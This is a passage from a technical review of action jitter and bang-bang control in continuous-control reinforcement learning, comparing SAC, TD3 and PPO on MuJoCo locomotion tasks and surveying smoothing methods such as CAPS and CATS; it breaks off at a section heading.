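Leaving a policy's exploration noise on during evaluation can affect its jitter score more than the choice of algorithm does. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) point out in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that independent noise at every step causes jerky motion on real robots. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would alone produce a score of about 2.1 over 1,000 steps, higher than any PPO score in the table above. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by scoring the mean command, and Ko and colleagues also evaluate their policies without noise. Even if noise had been left on, it could not explain why SAC is smoother than TD3, because it would raise SAC's score.

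A jitter score computed from a policy's unclipped means can count changes that never reach the motors. The mean of a PPO policy often has no built-in limit, so it can alternate between 1.5 and 3 while the motor receives a constant 1 after clipping. Squashed policies such as SAC's cannot produce means outside the command range, so experimenters who compare the two should score the commands that reach the motors.

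Noisy sensors can also change how algorithms rank on jitter. Ahn and colleagues added random errors to every sensor reading, scaled to how much that reading normally varies. On Walker2d without errors, PPO had a jitter score of 1.68 and SAC 1.27. With errors of up to 0.4 standard deviations, PPO scored 2.29 and SAC 2.51, though SAC still earned a much higher average return, 3,427 against 1,940. On Hopper, even errors of up to 0.1 standard deviations raised SAC's jitter score from 1.51 to 2.20, while its average return changed by only about 1%.

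The score depends on the control frequency, although Christmann and colleagues describe it as independent, unless the oscillation always takes the same number of control steps, such as one cycle every four steps. On the larger scale, a 5 Hz oscillation of size 0.2 scores 0.01 at 100 steps per second and 0.02 at 50, even though the motor receives nearly the same signal. Researchers who compare robots with different control frequencies need to correct for this difference.

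The control frequency may also affect what a policy learns. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seemed more prone to rough control when they could act much faster than the body could respond. A single alternating command then has little effect on the motion, so the policy loses little reward by sending it. They compared different tasks rather than training the same task at several frequencies. In Gymnasium, Ant receives 20 commands per second, while Hopper and Walker2d receive 125. The smaller gap between TD3 and SAC on Ant would fit their observation, but the bodies also differ in many other ways.

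### The ranking that holds

The best-supported difference is that TD3 produces rougher actions than SAC on LunarLander, Pendulum, Hopper and Walker2d. DDPG was as rough as TD3 on the two of these tasks where Mysore and colleagues tested it, but on Ant it did not learn to walk well enough for a fair comparison. Neither PPO nor SAC is consistently smoother than the other. None of the comparisons includes DecQN or MPO, the algorithm Seyde and colleagues used for most of their bang-bang experiments, so it is unknown how those two rank.

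Even the smoother algorithms produce a lot of jitter. SAC's scores on Hopper range from 0.7 to 1.5, two to five times the score of a regular full-size square wave. A perfectly regular bang-bang gait could not score that high, so much of the signal must consist of irregular changes, though their size is unknown.

### A task where the best policy is smooth

The difference between algorithms largely disappeared on Mysore and colleagues' tracking task, in which a single number has to follow a target. All of the algorithms learned a similar, nearly two-valued response, which cannot be explained as optimal because the ideal action equals the gap between the number and the target.

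Suppose the gap is 0.1. The ideal agent sends 0.1 and then stops. An agent that can send only 1 or -1 overshoots to a gap of -0.9, returns to 0.1, and repeats this while the target stays still. Its average distance from the target is 0.5 instead of 0.

The theoretical argument for extreme commands assumes that a control step is short enough for the value of an action to be nearly linear between -1 and 1. That assumption fails on the tracking task, where a single command can move the number past the target. The value therefore peaks inside the range, where the action equals the gap to the target, and an accurate critic would reproduce this peak.

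With the same architecture and an added smoothness regulariser, TD3 learned a response much closer to the ideal straight line. The roughness therefore came from the training process, not from the task or a limit on what the network could represent.

This fits Novati and Koumoutsakos's suspicion that a critic with no peak inside the action range drives the commands to their limits, although Mysore and colleagues did not examine the critics. An inaccurate slope of Q cannot be the only cause if PPO behaved similarly, because PPO does not use that slope. The tracking task shows that these algorithms can learn rough control even where smooth control would earn more reward, but it is far simpler than walking, so it cannot show how much of the jitter in a running gait has the same cause.

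## Why the return does not register jitter

Jitter can lower a policy's return in two ways. The reward may penalize the commands themselves, or the shaking may disturb the motion that earns the reward. On most locomotion benchmarks the penalty is small or absent, and the body's inertia smooths out most fast shaking.

### Reward formulas

Many Control Suite rewards use a function called *tolerance*, which ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* adapts for another simulator. It returns 1 when a quantity such as speed or head height is within a target range, and a value between 0 and 1 otherwise. On six of the eight tasks that Seyde and colleagues list, the reward depends only on how the body moves, so it does not penalize the commands themselves. The speed term also stops rising at a target speed, which is 0.5 metres per second on Quadruped Walk, so a quadruped that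 stays upright and above that speed receives the same reward whether or not its motors shake.

Humanoid Walk has a small action cost. In the code that ManiSkill adapted from the Control Suite, the reward for posture and speed is only the starting point. The program multiplies it by

(4 + u)/5

where u is the average of 1 - a² over all actuators. If every command is zero, u is 1 and the factor is 1. If every command is at a limit, u is 0 and the factor is 0.8. A humanoid that walks perfectly with nothing but full-strength commands can therefore still reach a return of 800 out of 1,000. A return of 900 requires an average squared command of at most 0.5, which a policy could meet with half its commands at the limits and the other half at zero.

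Gymnasium's tasks reward speed without an upper limit and subtract an action cost. On Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, the reward per step is

v - 0.1·S

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and S is the sum of the squared commands. With six commands between -1 and 1, S is at most 6 and the cost at most 0.6. The formulas on Gymnasium's pages for *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* add a fixed bonus for every step in a healthy posture. Ant and Humanoid also have a penalty for contact forces, which is at most 0.04 per step on Ant.

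The table compares the largest possible action cost with a typical reward. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the typical reward is SimbaV2's return divided by 1,000 steps. For Walker2d, it is SAC's return in the *POISE* experiments. For Hopper, it comes from Gymnasium's reward threshold, a return of 3,800. For Humanoid, it comes from the formula at 1 metre per second, before any costs.

| Task | Reward per step, without contact costs | Largest action cost | Typical reward | Largest cost as a share |
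|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 + v - 0.001·S | 0.003 | 3.8 | 0.1% |
| Walker2d | 1 + v - 0.001·S | 0.006 | 4.8 | 0.1% |
| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25·v - 0.1·S | 0.27 | 6.25 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | v - 0.1·S | 0.6 | 12.0 | 5% |
| Ant | 1 + v - 0.5·S | 4.0 | 7.4 | 54% |

The action cost is practically zero on Hopper and Walker2d but large on Ant. With all eight motors at full strength, an ant at speed v earns v - 3 per step, so it has to run faster than 4 metres per second to beat an ant that stands still with its motors off. If it hasn't learned to move yet, it loses 3 points per step and would get a higher return by ending the episode immediately. This makes Ant hard for a policy restricted to extreme commands, although the experiments with Bernoulli policies on the Control Suite could not show it.

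Even on Ant, the return doesn't show how a policy uses its motors. A return of 7,429 could come from an ant that runs at 6.4 metres per second with very small motor commands, or from one that runs at 10.4 metres per second with every motor at full strength.

The weight of the action cost is a design choice. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, an introduction to the current versions of these tasks by their maintainer, the Farama Foundation, recommends starting with a weight of 0 for a new robot and raising it as needed. One of its examples replaces the ant with a model of ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, and lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.001.

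### What a squared cost charges for

An actuator that alternates between +0.3 and -0.3 incurs the same action penalty per step as one that stays at 0.3, because the square is 0.09 either way. The penalty is summed over individual commands, so their order doesn't affect it. A policy that sends +1 for thirty steps and then -1 for thirty steps gets the same total penalty as one that switches between +1 and -1 at every step over the same sixty steps.

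A squared penalty on actions can still discourage jitter indirectly. Commands that alternate between +0.3 and -0.3 average to zero and barely move the body, so a policy could send 0 instead and avoid the penalty. If a movement requires an average command of m and the policy alternates between m + d and m - d, the average squared command is m² + d². With m = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the commands alternate between 0.8 and -0.2, and the jitter raises the average square from 0.09 to 0.34. This increase discourages jitter if the penalty's weight is large enough to matter.

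In the next table, the middle column gives the penalty for shaking every actuator for 1,000 steps by 30% of full strength around the command it needs. The last column gives the extra forward distance that would offset the penalty for one full-strength command by one actuator for one step.

| Task | Cost of 30% shaking per episode | Distance that pays for one full command |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.27 | 0.008 mm |
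| Walker2d | 0.54 | 0.008 mm |
| Humanoid | 24 | 0.19 mm |
| HalfCheetah | 54 | 5 mm |
| Ant | 360 | 25 mm |

On Walker2d, shaking all six motors vigorously lowers the return by about half a point out of nearly 5,000, which is too little for any benchmark to detect. On Ant, vigorous shaking lowers the return by 360 points, but even this could go unnoticed in a comparison of average returns. Mysore and colleagues tested 11 SAC agents on Ant, and the agents' returns had a standard deviation of 1,522, so the standard error of their average was about 460 points.

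Under the clipped formula for a quadratic cost, saturation is worthwhile when a full-strength push gains more than twice the distance in the table. That threshold is 0.016 millimetres on Walker2d, so almost any useful push should be at full strength. On Ant it is 50 millimetres, so intermediate commands should be much more common.

If the action cost restrained jitter, Ant policies should also shake less than Hopper or Walker2d policies. The published smoothness scores can't show whether they do, because the scores depend on the control frequency, which is much lower on Ant. The same slow leg movement at 2 cycles per second adds about six times as much to the score on Ant as on Hopper or Walker2d.

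### How the body filters fast commands

A penalty is unnecessary if jitter spoils the motion, because the policy then loses reward for speed or posture. Inertia usually prevents this. A force that swings back and forth f times per second, with a peak of F, gives a free mass m a speed that swings by

F/(2πf·m)

to either side, and a position that swings by

F/((2πf)²·m)

Speed is acceleration summed over time, and position is speed summed over time. When the force oscillates at frequency f, each summation divides the amplitude of the oscillation by 2πf. A force that peaks at 1 newton on a 1 kilogram mass therefore makes the speed oscillate with an amplitude of 1/(2πf) meters per second and the position with an amplitude of 1/(2πf)² meters.

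| Oscillations per second | Swing in speed | Swing in position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 mm/s | 6.3 mm |
| 25 | 6.4 mm/s | 0.04 mm |

A force that alternates at 25 cycles per second moves a mass 156 times less than an equally strong force at 2 cycles per second, which is about the pace of a stride. The mass acts as a *low-pass filter*, a system that passes slow signals and weakens fast ones. A command at the slower rate can therefore swing a leg, while one at the faster rate produces a barely visible tremor.

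Even the remaining change in speed largely cancels out of the return. Gymnasium's reward is proportional to speed, as is the Control Suite Cheetah's reward up to 10 metres per second. If jitter makes a runner slightly faster for one step and slightly slower for the next, the gain in reward cancels the loss. Where the reward is flat above a target speed, the change doesn't affect the reward as long as the runner stays above the target.

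Jitter can affect real bodies more than this calculation suggests, because they aren't free masses. A foot that weighs 100 grams moves ten times as far as a 1-kilogram mass under the same force. It may also briefly lose its grip when it shakes against the ground. Jitter can even raise the return, as it did for Peng and van de Panne's simulated dog if they were right that shaking delayed the end of its episodes.

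### Costs outside the simulation

The standard tasks don't model the heat, battery drain or gear wear of physical motors. Seyde and colleagues contrast their benchmarks with robotic hardware, where energy and maintenance influence the choice of controller. The Gymnasium tasks also leave out motor lag. A command directly sets the torque at a joint, so the torque can reverse completely from one step to the next, whereas the electric current in a real motor takes time to change.

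The squared action cost corresponds to one physical quantity, the heat from a motor's winding. This heat grows with the square of the current, and torque is roughly proportional to current. A command that alternates between +0.3 and -0.3 therefore heats the winding about as much as a steady 0.3, and the formula gives both the same cost. Repeated reversals can also wear down gears, but the formula misses this because it ignores the order of the commands.

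A reward could account for the order of commands by penalizing the difference between successive ones, but the critic would then need information that many tasks don't supply. HalfCheetah's 17 observations are positions and velocities, which don't show whether a command of 0.3 follows one of 0.2 or one of -1, so a critic can only estimate the average penalty. Gymnasium's Humanoid observations do include the forces that the actuators applied at the joints, but the task's reward doesn't encourage the policy to keep those forces steady. Mysore and colleagues point out that no part of the standard reinforcement learning method accounts for smoothness on its own.

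### How little one command changes the value

An algorithm also has difficulty learning which single command is better, because each lasts only a few milliseconds. The difference in value between full force in one direction and full force in the other is 2·w·Δt, which shrinks as the control step gets shorter.

A simple runner shows how small this difference can be. It has a mass of 1 kilogram, moves at 5 metres per second and receives a tenth of its speed as reward at every step, as the Cheetah does. Friction removes about 63% of any extra speed within half a second. The table compares one step of full force (1 newton) forwards with one step of full force backwards. The discount factor rises with the control frequency so that the agent plans the same number of seconds ahead at every frequency.

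| Control steps per second | Discount factor | Total value Q | Difference between the two commands | Difference as a share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 25 | 0.069 | 0.27% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.14% |
| 500 | 0.998 | 250 | 0.067 | 0.03% |

At 500 steps per second, the critic has to learn values around 250 accurately enough to detect a difference of 0.067 between the two commands. If its errors on the two commands differ by more than that, about 0.03% of the total value, it can rank the wrong one higher. An error that raises both estimates equally doesn't change the ranking.

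Control still matters even though the difference is small. At 100 steps per second, a runner that pushes backwards for one second makes the same small mistake 100 times in a row and slows down noticeably. But a policy that pushes the wrong way on every other step moves almost like a policy that always outputs zero.

Nooranbakht and colleagues measured how much SGQN's value estimates differ between the nine commands for an actuator. During training, they kept a running average of each command's value over the states in which it was computed. At the end, the highest and lowest of the nine averages differed by 0.5% to 2.9% of their mean, depending on the task. Because SGQN averages over all actuators, one actuator's command changes the value of the whole action by even less, so the last column divides the measured difference by the number of actuators.

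| Task | Actuators | Difference across nine commands | Effect on the value of the whole action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| Walker Walk | 6 | 1.0% | 0.17% |
| Walker Run | 6 | 1.1% | 0.18% |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 2.6% | 0.22% |
| Hopper Hop | 4 | 2.9% | 0.73% |

These numbers are the size expected from the theory, but they are weak evidence that the choice of command hardly matters in any given state, because, as Nooranbakht and colleagues point out, averaging over states can hide differences between commands. Suppose that in half of all states a command of 1 is worth 51 and a command of -1 is worth 49, and that the values are reversed in the other half. Both commands then average 50, although choosing the wrong one always loses about 4%. A gait in which each leg pushes forwards and backwards for equal times could easily produce this pattern.

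The averages can also be biased toward commands that joined the list late in training. Such a command's average covers only the later estimates, so if estimates rise as the agent improves, the command looks better than the others even when it isn't.

The estimates were still informative enough to control the body, since SGQN relied on them for nearly all its commands and learned a fast gait on Cheetah Run. But they may not be enough to identify the best command when two are almost tied.

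### The flat Q-landscape

*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) combines inertia and the weak learning signal into one explanation, the *flat Q-landscape problem*. A standard critic evaluates one state and one command at a time, without comparing successive commands. Because of the body's inertia, smooth and jittery command sequences lead to nearly the same states, so the critic assigns them nearly the same value. The critic's slope therefore does not push the policy toward the smooth sequence.

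The argument works for command sequences with the same average, such as a steady 0.3 and an alternation between 0.8 and -0.2. Shamass states the condition as commands of the same average magnitude, which is slightly too loose, because a steady 0.3 and an alternation between +0.3 and -0.3 also meet it but move a body very differently.

The evidence in *ZAPS-DA* comes from simulated driving. In one simulator, a second network that learned to imitate smoothed commands reduced steering jitter at least 14-fold, while the reward fell by about 6%, a loss that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Like most Control Suite tasks, the driving task had no smoothness term in its reward, but a car has steadier contact with the ground than a running animal. The result therefore shows that jitter can have almost no effect on the reward, but only suggests that the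 same is true for a gait.

Flat values allow jitter but do not cause it, since a policy that always sent 0 would do equally well if all commands had exactly the same value. Critic error may be the cause, because it can switch the preferred command from one extreme to the other when the two are almost tied. The *POISE* measurements on Hopper fit this explanation, as the action with the highest estimated value kept jumping.

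SAC's entropy bonus should reduce the effect, because it pulls the average command towards zero when all commands have nearly equal values. TD3 has nothing comparable. This would help explain why TD3 is much rougher than SAC on Hopper and Walker2d, where the action penalty is almost zero, but only slightly rougher on Ant, where a large action penalty gives each command a clearer optimum.

Ant's slower control explains the same pattern equally well, since Mysore and colleagues observed that fast control goes with rough policies. They found this unintuitive because engineers normally sample a system several times faster than it can respond, which helps them separate noise from real motion. They also say these fast-acting systems have the most room for smoother control. The Farama Foundation recommends control steps of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds, and notes that shorter steps allow more precise movement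 but require more actions to reach a goal. Hopper and Walker2d use 0.008 seconds by default, just below that range.

Training Ant at 125 steps per second, or Hopper with Ant's action cost, would distinguish between the two explanations. For a fair comparison, the Ant experiment would also need an adjusted discount factor, since otherwise the agent would plan less far ahead.

### Exploit, correct solution or by-product

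Rough control can be read as an exploit of an incomplete reward, in which the designer wanted a gait that a robot could use but forgot to penalize heat and wear. If so, a rough policy should score higher than a smooth one on the original reward. Adding the missing penalties should make the policy smoother and lower its score on the original reward.

Someone could also consider the same policy a correct solution, because the designer asked for speed and full-strength commands are the fastest way to run. That person would expect exactly the same results. The two views differ only about what the designer intended, so measuring the policy's behaviour cannot show which is right.

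Both fit the evidence on saturation fairly well. Optimal control theory predicts extreme commands when there is no action cost, and policies restricted to such commands lose little or no performance on the Control Suite. The theory also predicts that extreme commands should become rarer as the action cost rises. The calculations for Walker2d and Ant make this prediction easy to test.

Jitter is harder to explain as optimal behavior. A running gait should need only a few switches per stride. Except in special cases such as Fuller's problem, a policy that can output any value between -1 and 1 usually gains nothing by switching rapidly, especially throughout an episode.

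If jitter is instead a by-product of learning when individual commands hardly affect the return, smoothing the actions should lower the return little or not at all. Policies with equal returns should differ widely in jitter, depending on the algorithm and the random seed. Jitter should also increase as control steps become shorter, and a very small penalty should remove most of it.

Jitter differed by more than a factor of two at similar returns, both between PPO versions on Dog Stand and between TD3 and SAC on Walker2d. If jitter were an important source of reward, the returns should have differed visibly too.

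*Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that jitter can be a harmless by-product. In the video game Breakout, a well-trained agent may twitch the paddle while the ball is far away because moving it then loses no points and no action is better than another. In the discussion below the post, a reader inferred that jitter should disappear where movement is penalized or where a wrong step means a fatal fall. The post's author agreed and thought, from memory, that this was generally true.

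Hopper seems to contradict the prediction that policies jitter less when jitter endangers the agent. Gymnasium ends an episode when the hopper's torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or sinks below 0.7 metres, yet TD3 has its highest smoothness scores, which indicate more jitter, on this task. But a fast tremor hardly tilts a heavy torso, so most of Hopper's jitter may be too fast to risk a fall, in which case the prediction doesn't apply to it.

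Jitter may also be a less harmless by-product, a symptom of poor value estimates. If two states are almost identical, an accurate critic should usually rank the same command highest in both. When the top-ranked command keeps changing, the estimates are probably unreliable, and they may be just as unreliable in states where the choice matters. If this explanation is right, better-trained agents should jitter less, and smoothing can even raise the return. The tracking task of Mysore and colleagues supports it, because the agents there oscillated even though every oscillation reduced their reward, which indifference cannot explain.

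Comparing jitter across the phases of a single gait could show whether it persists because it barely affects the return or because of poor estimates. A leg's exact commands probably matter less while it swings through the air than while it supports the body. Jitter should therefore occur mainly during the swing if it has little effect on the return, but in both phases if unreliable estimates cause it. Smoothness scores can't show this difference because they combine all the commands in an episode.

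### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* means that an agent satisfies the literal objective but not the designer's intention. Whether saturation qualifies depends on the purpose of the task. Tassa and colleagues describe the Control Suite as a set of performance benchmarks for learning agents. A policy that runs at full force meets the objective of such a benchmark, since nothing in the task represents a physical motor. If an engineer uses the same reward to train a controller for a real robot, leaving the motors out of the reward is a specification mistake, and a policy that gains speed by overloading them exploits it.

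Most jitter is a poor fit for the term "reward gaming", because gaming requires that the unwanted behaviour raise the score. Most shaking leaves the score unchanged, so the reward merely fails to rule it out. Peng and van de Panne's dog would be a real case of gaming if its shaking did prolong the episodes.

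## Experiments that penalise or train away rough control

If jitter is only a by-product of learning, removing it should reduce return very little. Researchers have tested this either by subtracting a penalty for jitter from the reward, which changes the task, or by leaving the reward alone and adding a smoothness term to the training loss.

### Costs in the reward

In 2021, Seyde and colleagues added two costs to the rewards of the Control Suite's Walker and Quadruped: an action cost on the squared commands and an action-change cost on the difference between successive commands. They trained Gaussian policies with one or both costs, and also scored the policies with the original reward. For the action-change cost, they added the previous action to the observations so that the critic could account for that cost.

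With the penalties, the Quadruped's mean commands became smaller and changed more gradually. Its return on the original reward also fell in some versions, but no such loss was reported for the Walker. The smoother gaits were only slightly more robust to faulty sensors.

The performance loss on the Quadruped doesn't show that a quadruped needs jitter to run fast, because an action penalty also applies to useful pushes, and an agent can reduce it by running more slowly.

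### Sparse rewards

Action penalties were far more harmful when rewards were sparse. Seyde and colleagues built sparse-reward versions of Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run. For Walker and Quadruped, they set all rewards below 0.5 to zero and rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1. They then subtracted half the average squared command from the reward at each step.

Without an action cost, Gaussian, bang-bang and bang-off-bang policies ended with similar returns on the sparse Cartpole and Walker tasks, and the bang-bang policy learned fastest. With the cost, the bang-bang agents still solved the tasks, but the Gaussian and bang-off-bang agents stopped exploring and finished with returns of about zero.

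The formula for the cost explains why. A bang-bang policy pays exactly 0.5 at every step, whatever it does. A constant doesn't change which action is better, so the policy learns as if there were no cost. Over 1,000 steps its return starts at -500 and can rise to at most 500. A Gaussian policy with mean μ and spread σ pays about

0.5·(μ² + σ²)

per step and actuator, divided by the number of actuators, as long as few samples reach the limits. Until it has found a reward, it can only improve by shrinking μ and σ, and a smaller spread means less exploration. A bang-off-bang policy can avoid the cost by sending zero.

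A test with a point mass and no rewards had the same result. The bang-bang policy covered the largest area, and the action cost reduced only the other two policies' coverage.

Large commands therefore helped these agents find the reward, but the agents did not necessarily need them afterwards. A Gaussian policy that had found the same gait could have made its commands smaller and finished above 500.

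Growing Q-Networks, the 2024 method of Seyde and colleagues, add gentler commands only later in training. In their experiments, Seyde and colleagues subtracted c times the sum of the squared commands from the reward, with c at 0.1 or 0.5. Because the penalty is a sum, not an average, it can become large for bodies that need many commands. With c = 0.5, a Dog that sends 38 full-strength commands loses 19 points per step on a task whose maximum reward is 1 per step. Even with a perfect gait, the typical size of its commands has to stay below about 0.23 for a positive return.

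The larger penalty weight made the commands visibly smoother and only slightly reduced the return measured without the penalty. Growing Q-Networks were at least as smooth as D4PG, the continuous method trained with the same penalty, and D4PG failed to learn the Humanoid tasks. Agents with a fixed list of two commands ended with a lower return, and those with a fixed list of nine explored less well. Seyde and colleagues show these results only as charts, from four seeds, but they fit the sparse-reward experiments, in which the action penalty did most of its harm before the agent had learned to move.

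### Why reward costs need tuning

Christmann and colleagues point out that a policy may hardly move if the weight on the action-change penalty is too large, and may keep oscillating if it is too small. The right weight differs from task to task.

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, add that the agent has to discover smooth behaviour by trial and error from a reward that combines all the terms. Exploration noise makes this harder. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.18 to the average squared change in each command between steps, while a smooth full-strength stride of 2 cycles per second adds only 0.005 at 125 steps per second. Most of the penalty during training would then come from the noise rather than the policy itself. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties increased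 oscillation when rewards were sparse.

### Smoothness regularisers

CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), the regulariser that Mysore and colleagues introduced together with the smoothness score, moves the penalty into the training loss:

L = L_RL + λ_T·L_T + λ_S·L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) - π(s_t+1)‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) - π(s̄)‖, with s̄ drawn from a normal distribution around s_t

L_RL is the algorithm's ordinary loss, and the two λ are weights. The temporal term L_T compares the policy's outputs in two successive states. The spatial term L_S compares the policy's outputs in a real state and an artificial state near it.

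Suppose a command depends on one number x through tanh(k·x), and x moves from -0.01 to 0.01 in one step. With k = 1,000, the command jumps from -1 to 1, and the temporal term is 2. With k = 10, the command changes by 0.2. Training can compute how the term depends on k and lower k directly, without first trying smoother actions. This method doesn't need the previous command as an input, and the critic still learns the original reward.

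Several later methods change what the penalty compares or build the limit into the network:

| Method | How it smooths |
|---|---|
| L2C2 | Compares outputs in s_t and in a random state whose distance from s_t depends on how far the body moved in that step; does the same for the critic |
| Grad-CAPS | Penalises a change in the rate of change, a_t+1 - 2·a_t + a_t-1, relative to the overall change |
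| LipsNet | Divides the network's output by its own slope and multiplies it by a learned limit that depends on the state |
| ASAP | Trains a second output to predict the next command from the previous state, and penalises the gap between prediction and command; adds the Grad-CAPS term |

Grad-CAPS allows steady ramps because its penalty is based on the second difference of the commands. This difference is zero for the commands 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but 0.4 for 0.1, -0.1 and 0.1. The temporal term of CAPS penalises both sequences.

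The original L2C2 often smoothed very little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested it with SAC on Ant over a wide range of weights and saw only a slight effect. One cause is its distance measure. L2C2 is supposed to penalise differences between close states more strongly, but it sets the distance to the largest of several random numbers between 0 and 1, one per component of the state. With 30 components, the largest averages 0.97, so L2C2 treats nearly every sampled state as distant. Their revised version corrects this and two other flaws.

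Xie and colleagues penalise the slope directly by including in the loss the squared size of the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every command with respect to every component of the state. They make this quick to compute by using a policy that is linear in the body's state, so its Jacobian is the matrix that multiplies the state. With the same penalty weight on every task, simulated humanoids learned a backflip and several parkour moves with smooth commands, so even acrobatic moves do not require jitter.

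### Seven methods under PPO

Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods with plain PPO, using nine seeds each on eight simulated tasks. Four tasks came from Gymnasium. The other four ran in the simulator Isaac Gym, one with a robot hand turning a cube and three with a four-legged robot. They judged a combination of LipsNet and L2C2 the best. Its smoothness score (lower is smoother) was on average 26.8% below plain PPO's, and its return was at most 2.8% lower.

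The average leaves out Ant and LunarLander, where the results varied widely between methods. The full results for this combination look less uniform.

| Task | Return, plain PPO | Return, LipsNet + L2C2 | Change in smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a pacing gait | 697 | 678 | -24% |
| Following a set velocity | 5.98 | 5.83 | -35% |
| Handstand on the hind legs | 3.37 | 3.45 | -28% |
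| Robot hand | 5,025 | 4,913 | -14% |
| Pendulum | -944 | -870 | -17% |
| Reacher | -6.05 | -6.27 | -44% |
| Ant | 833 | 1,684 | -55% |
| LunarLander | 170 | -281 | -85% |

The loss on Reacher is 3.6%, slightly more than the stated worst case but well within the spread between seeds. The exception is LunarLander, where the smooth policies failed at the task. Christmann and colleagues suspect that training settled on smoothness too early, and they suggest a better schedule for the weights.

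The doubled return on Ant is weak evidence for smoothness. These agents trained for only 400,000 steps, and plain PPO averaged less than the 1,000 an ant would earn by standing still with its motors off for a whole episode.

The three four-legged tasks are more informative because training lasted 150 to 300 million steps. On these tasks, the smoothness score fell by about a quarter to a third while the return stayed within 3%. But their rewards may have made smoothing easier, because the handstand reward already discouraged joint changes and high speeds, and the velocity reward had its own regularisation terms.

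### A penalty that grows during training

In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues tested the kind of schedule that Christmann and colleagues had suggested. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), drops the spatial term of CAPS and raises the weight of the temporal term steadily from zero:

L = L_RL + (k/K)·λ·L_T

Here k counts the steps taken so far, K is the total number of training steps, and L_T is the average squared difference between the policy's mean commands in successive states. The agent can first learn to move and then learn to smooth its commands.

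The table gives averages over ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the returns.

| Algorithm and task | Return, plain | Return, CATS | Score, plain | Score, CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Ant | 3,656 ± 675 | 4,251 ± 471 | 2.286 | 0.557 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,656 ± 702 | 3,046 ± 514 | 1.507 | 0.259 |
| SAC, Walker2d | 4,189 ± 676 | 4,714 ± 314 | 1.268 | 0.419 |
| PPO, Ant | 1,411 ± 506 | 2,973 ± 140 | 1.464 | 0.127 |
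| PPO, Hopper | 2,658 ± 685 | 3,002 ± 488 | 1.162 | 0.222 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 3,510 ± 582 | 4,071 ± 614 | 1.682 | 0.407 |

The smoothness score fell by 67% to 91%, and no average return fell. PPO's gain in return on Ant is the only one where the intervals don't overlap, so the other gains may be chance. Much of the plain policies' jitter was evidently unnecessary for their returns.

The action cost in Ant may account for the gains from smoothing. If all eight motors shake by 39% of full strength around the command they need, the action cost from shaking is about 600 points per episode, roughly what SAC gained. PPO's gain would correspond to a shake of 62%. The smoothed ants may therefore have earned more reward without running faster. The action cost in Hopper and Walker2d is far too small to have this effect.

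On Hopper, CATS also scored below about 0.3, the score of a regular full-size square wave. These hoppers can't have been switching all three motors between the extremes at every stride, so they also did not need bang-bang control to reach a return of about 3,000.

The choice of settings favoured this outcome. Ahn and colleagues chose the smoothest setting whose average return stayed above the lower end of the plain algorithm's confidence interval, which was about 2,980 for SAC on Ant. The results show that such settings exist, but they don't establish that every temporal penalty is harmless. The researchers also took the settings for most of the competing methods from an earlier paper, so CATS's lead over those methods is less certain.

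### Why a temporal penalty also helps against noise

Ahn and colleagues found an indirect connection between CATS and lower sensitivity to sensor errors, even though CATS compares only successive states and sensor errors can point in any direction. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal term draws the command in each towards the command in that next state, and so draws the two commands towards each other.

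Let D be the average squared difference between the commands in two states drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. They proved that

D ≤ 2·L_T

The proof uses the fact that the average squared distance of a set of commands from any fixed value, here the command in the next state, is at least the variance of the set. The variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws from the set. For example, if the command is equally likely to be 0.3 or -0.3 and the next command is 0, then L_T is 0.09 and D is 0.18, its upper limit of twice L_T.

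The bound covers only states that share a next state. Ahn and colleagues assumed that neighbouring states usually do, and tested this separately. In pairs of states with nearly the same next state, CATS reduced the squared difference between SAC's commands on Hopper from 0.172 to 0.007. With sensor errors of up to 0.3 standard deviations, SAC's return on Hopper was 1,777 without CATS and 2,488 with it. This difference is well beyond the uncertainty, and it shows that sensitivity to small changes in the state reduced reward when the readings were noisy.

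### When to start smoothing

Ahn and colleagues tested the schedule by also training policies with a constant penalty, at either the final weight or half of it. The timing of the penalty made a large difference on Ant with SAC.

| Penalty, SAC on Ant | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Half weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Full weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 |
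| Rising from zero to full weight (CATS) | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The half-weight policy and CATS were about equally smooth and had the same average penalty weight, but CATS earned 1,122 points more. An ant can evidently earn that return with smooth commands, but SAC has trouble finding such a gait when the penalty applies from the start. This result resembles those of the sparse-reward experiments, although here the penalty was in the training loss. With PPO on Ant, all three schedules gave returns close to 3,000, so the effect depends on the algorithm.

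Kwak and Hwang fine-tuned SAC policies that had already finished training, so that their commands stayed close to a prediction of their own next command. The smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell by 15% on average over four tasks. The return rose from 3,330 to 3,478 on Hopper and fell from 4,467 to 4,419 on Walker2d, both small changes compared with the spread between runs. Fine-tuning could thus reduce a finished policy's jitter without requiring a new gait.

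### A humanoid that did better without the penalties

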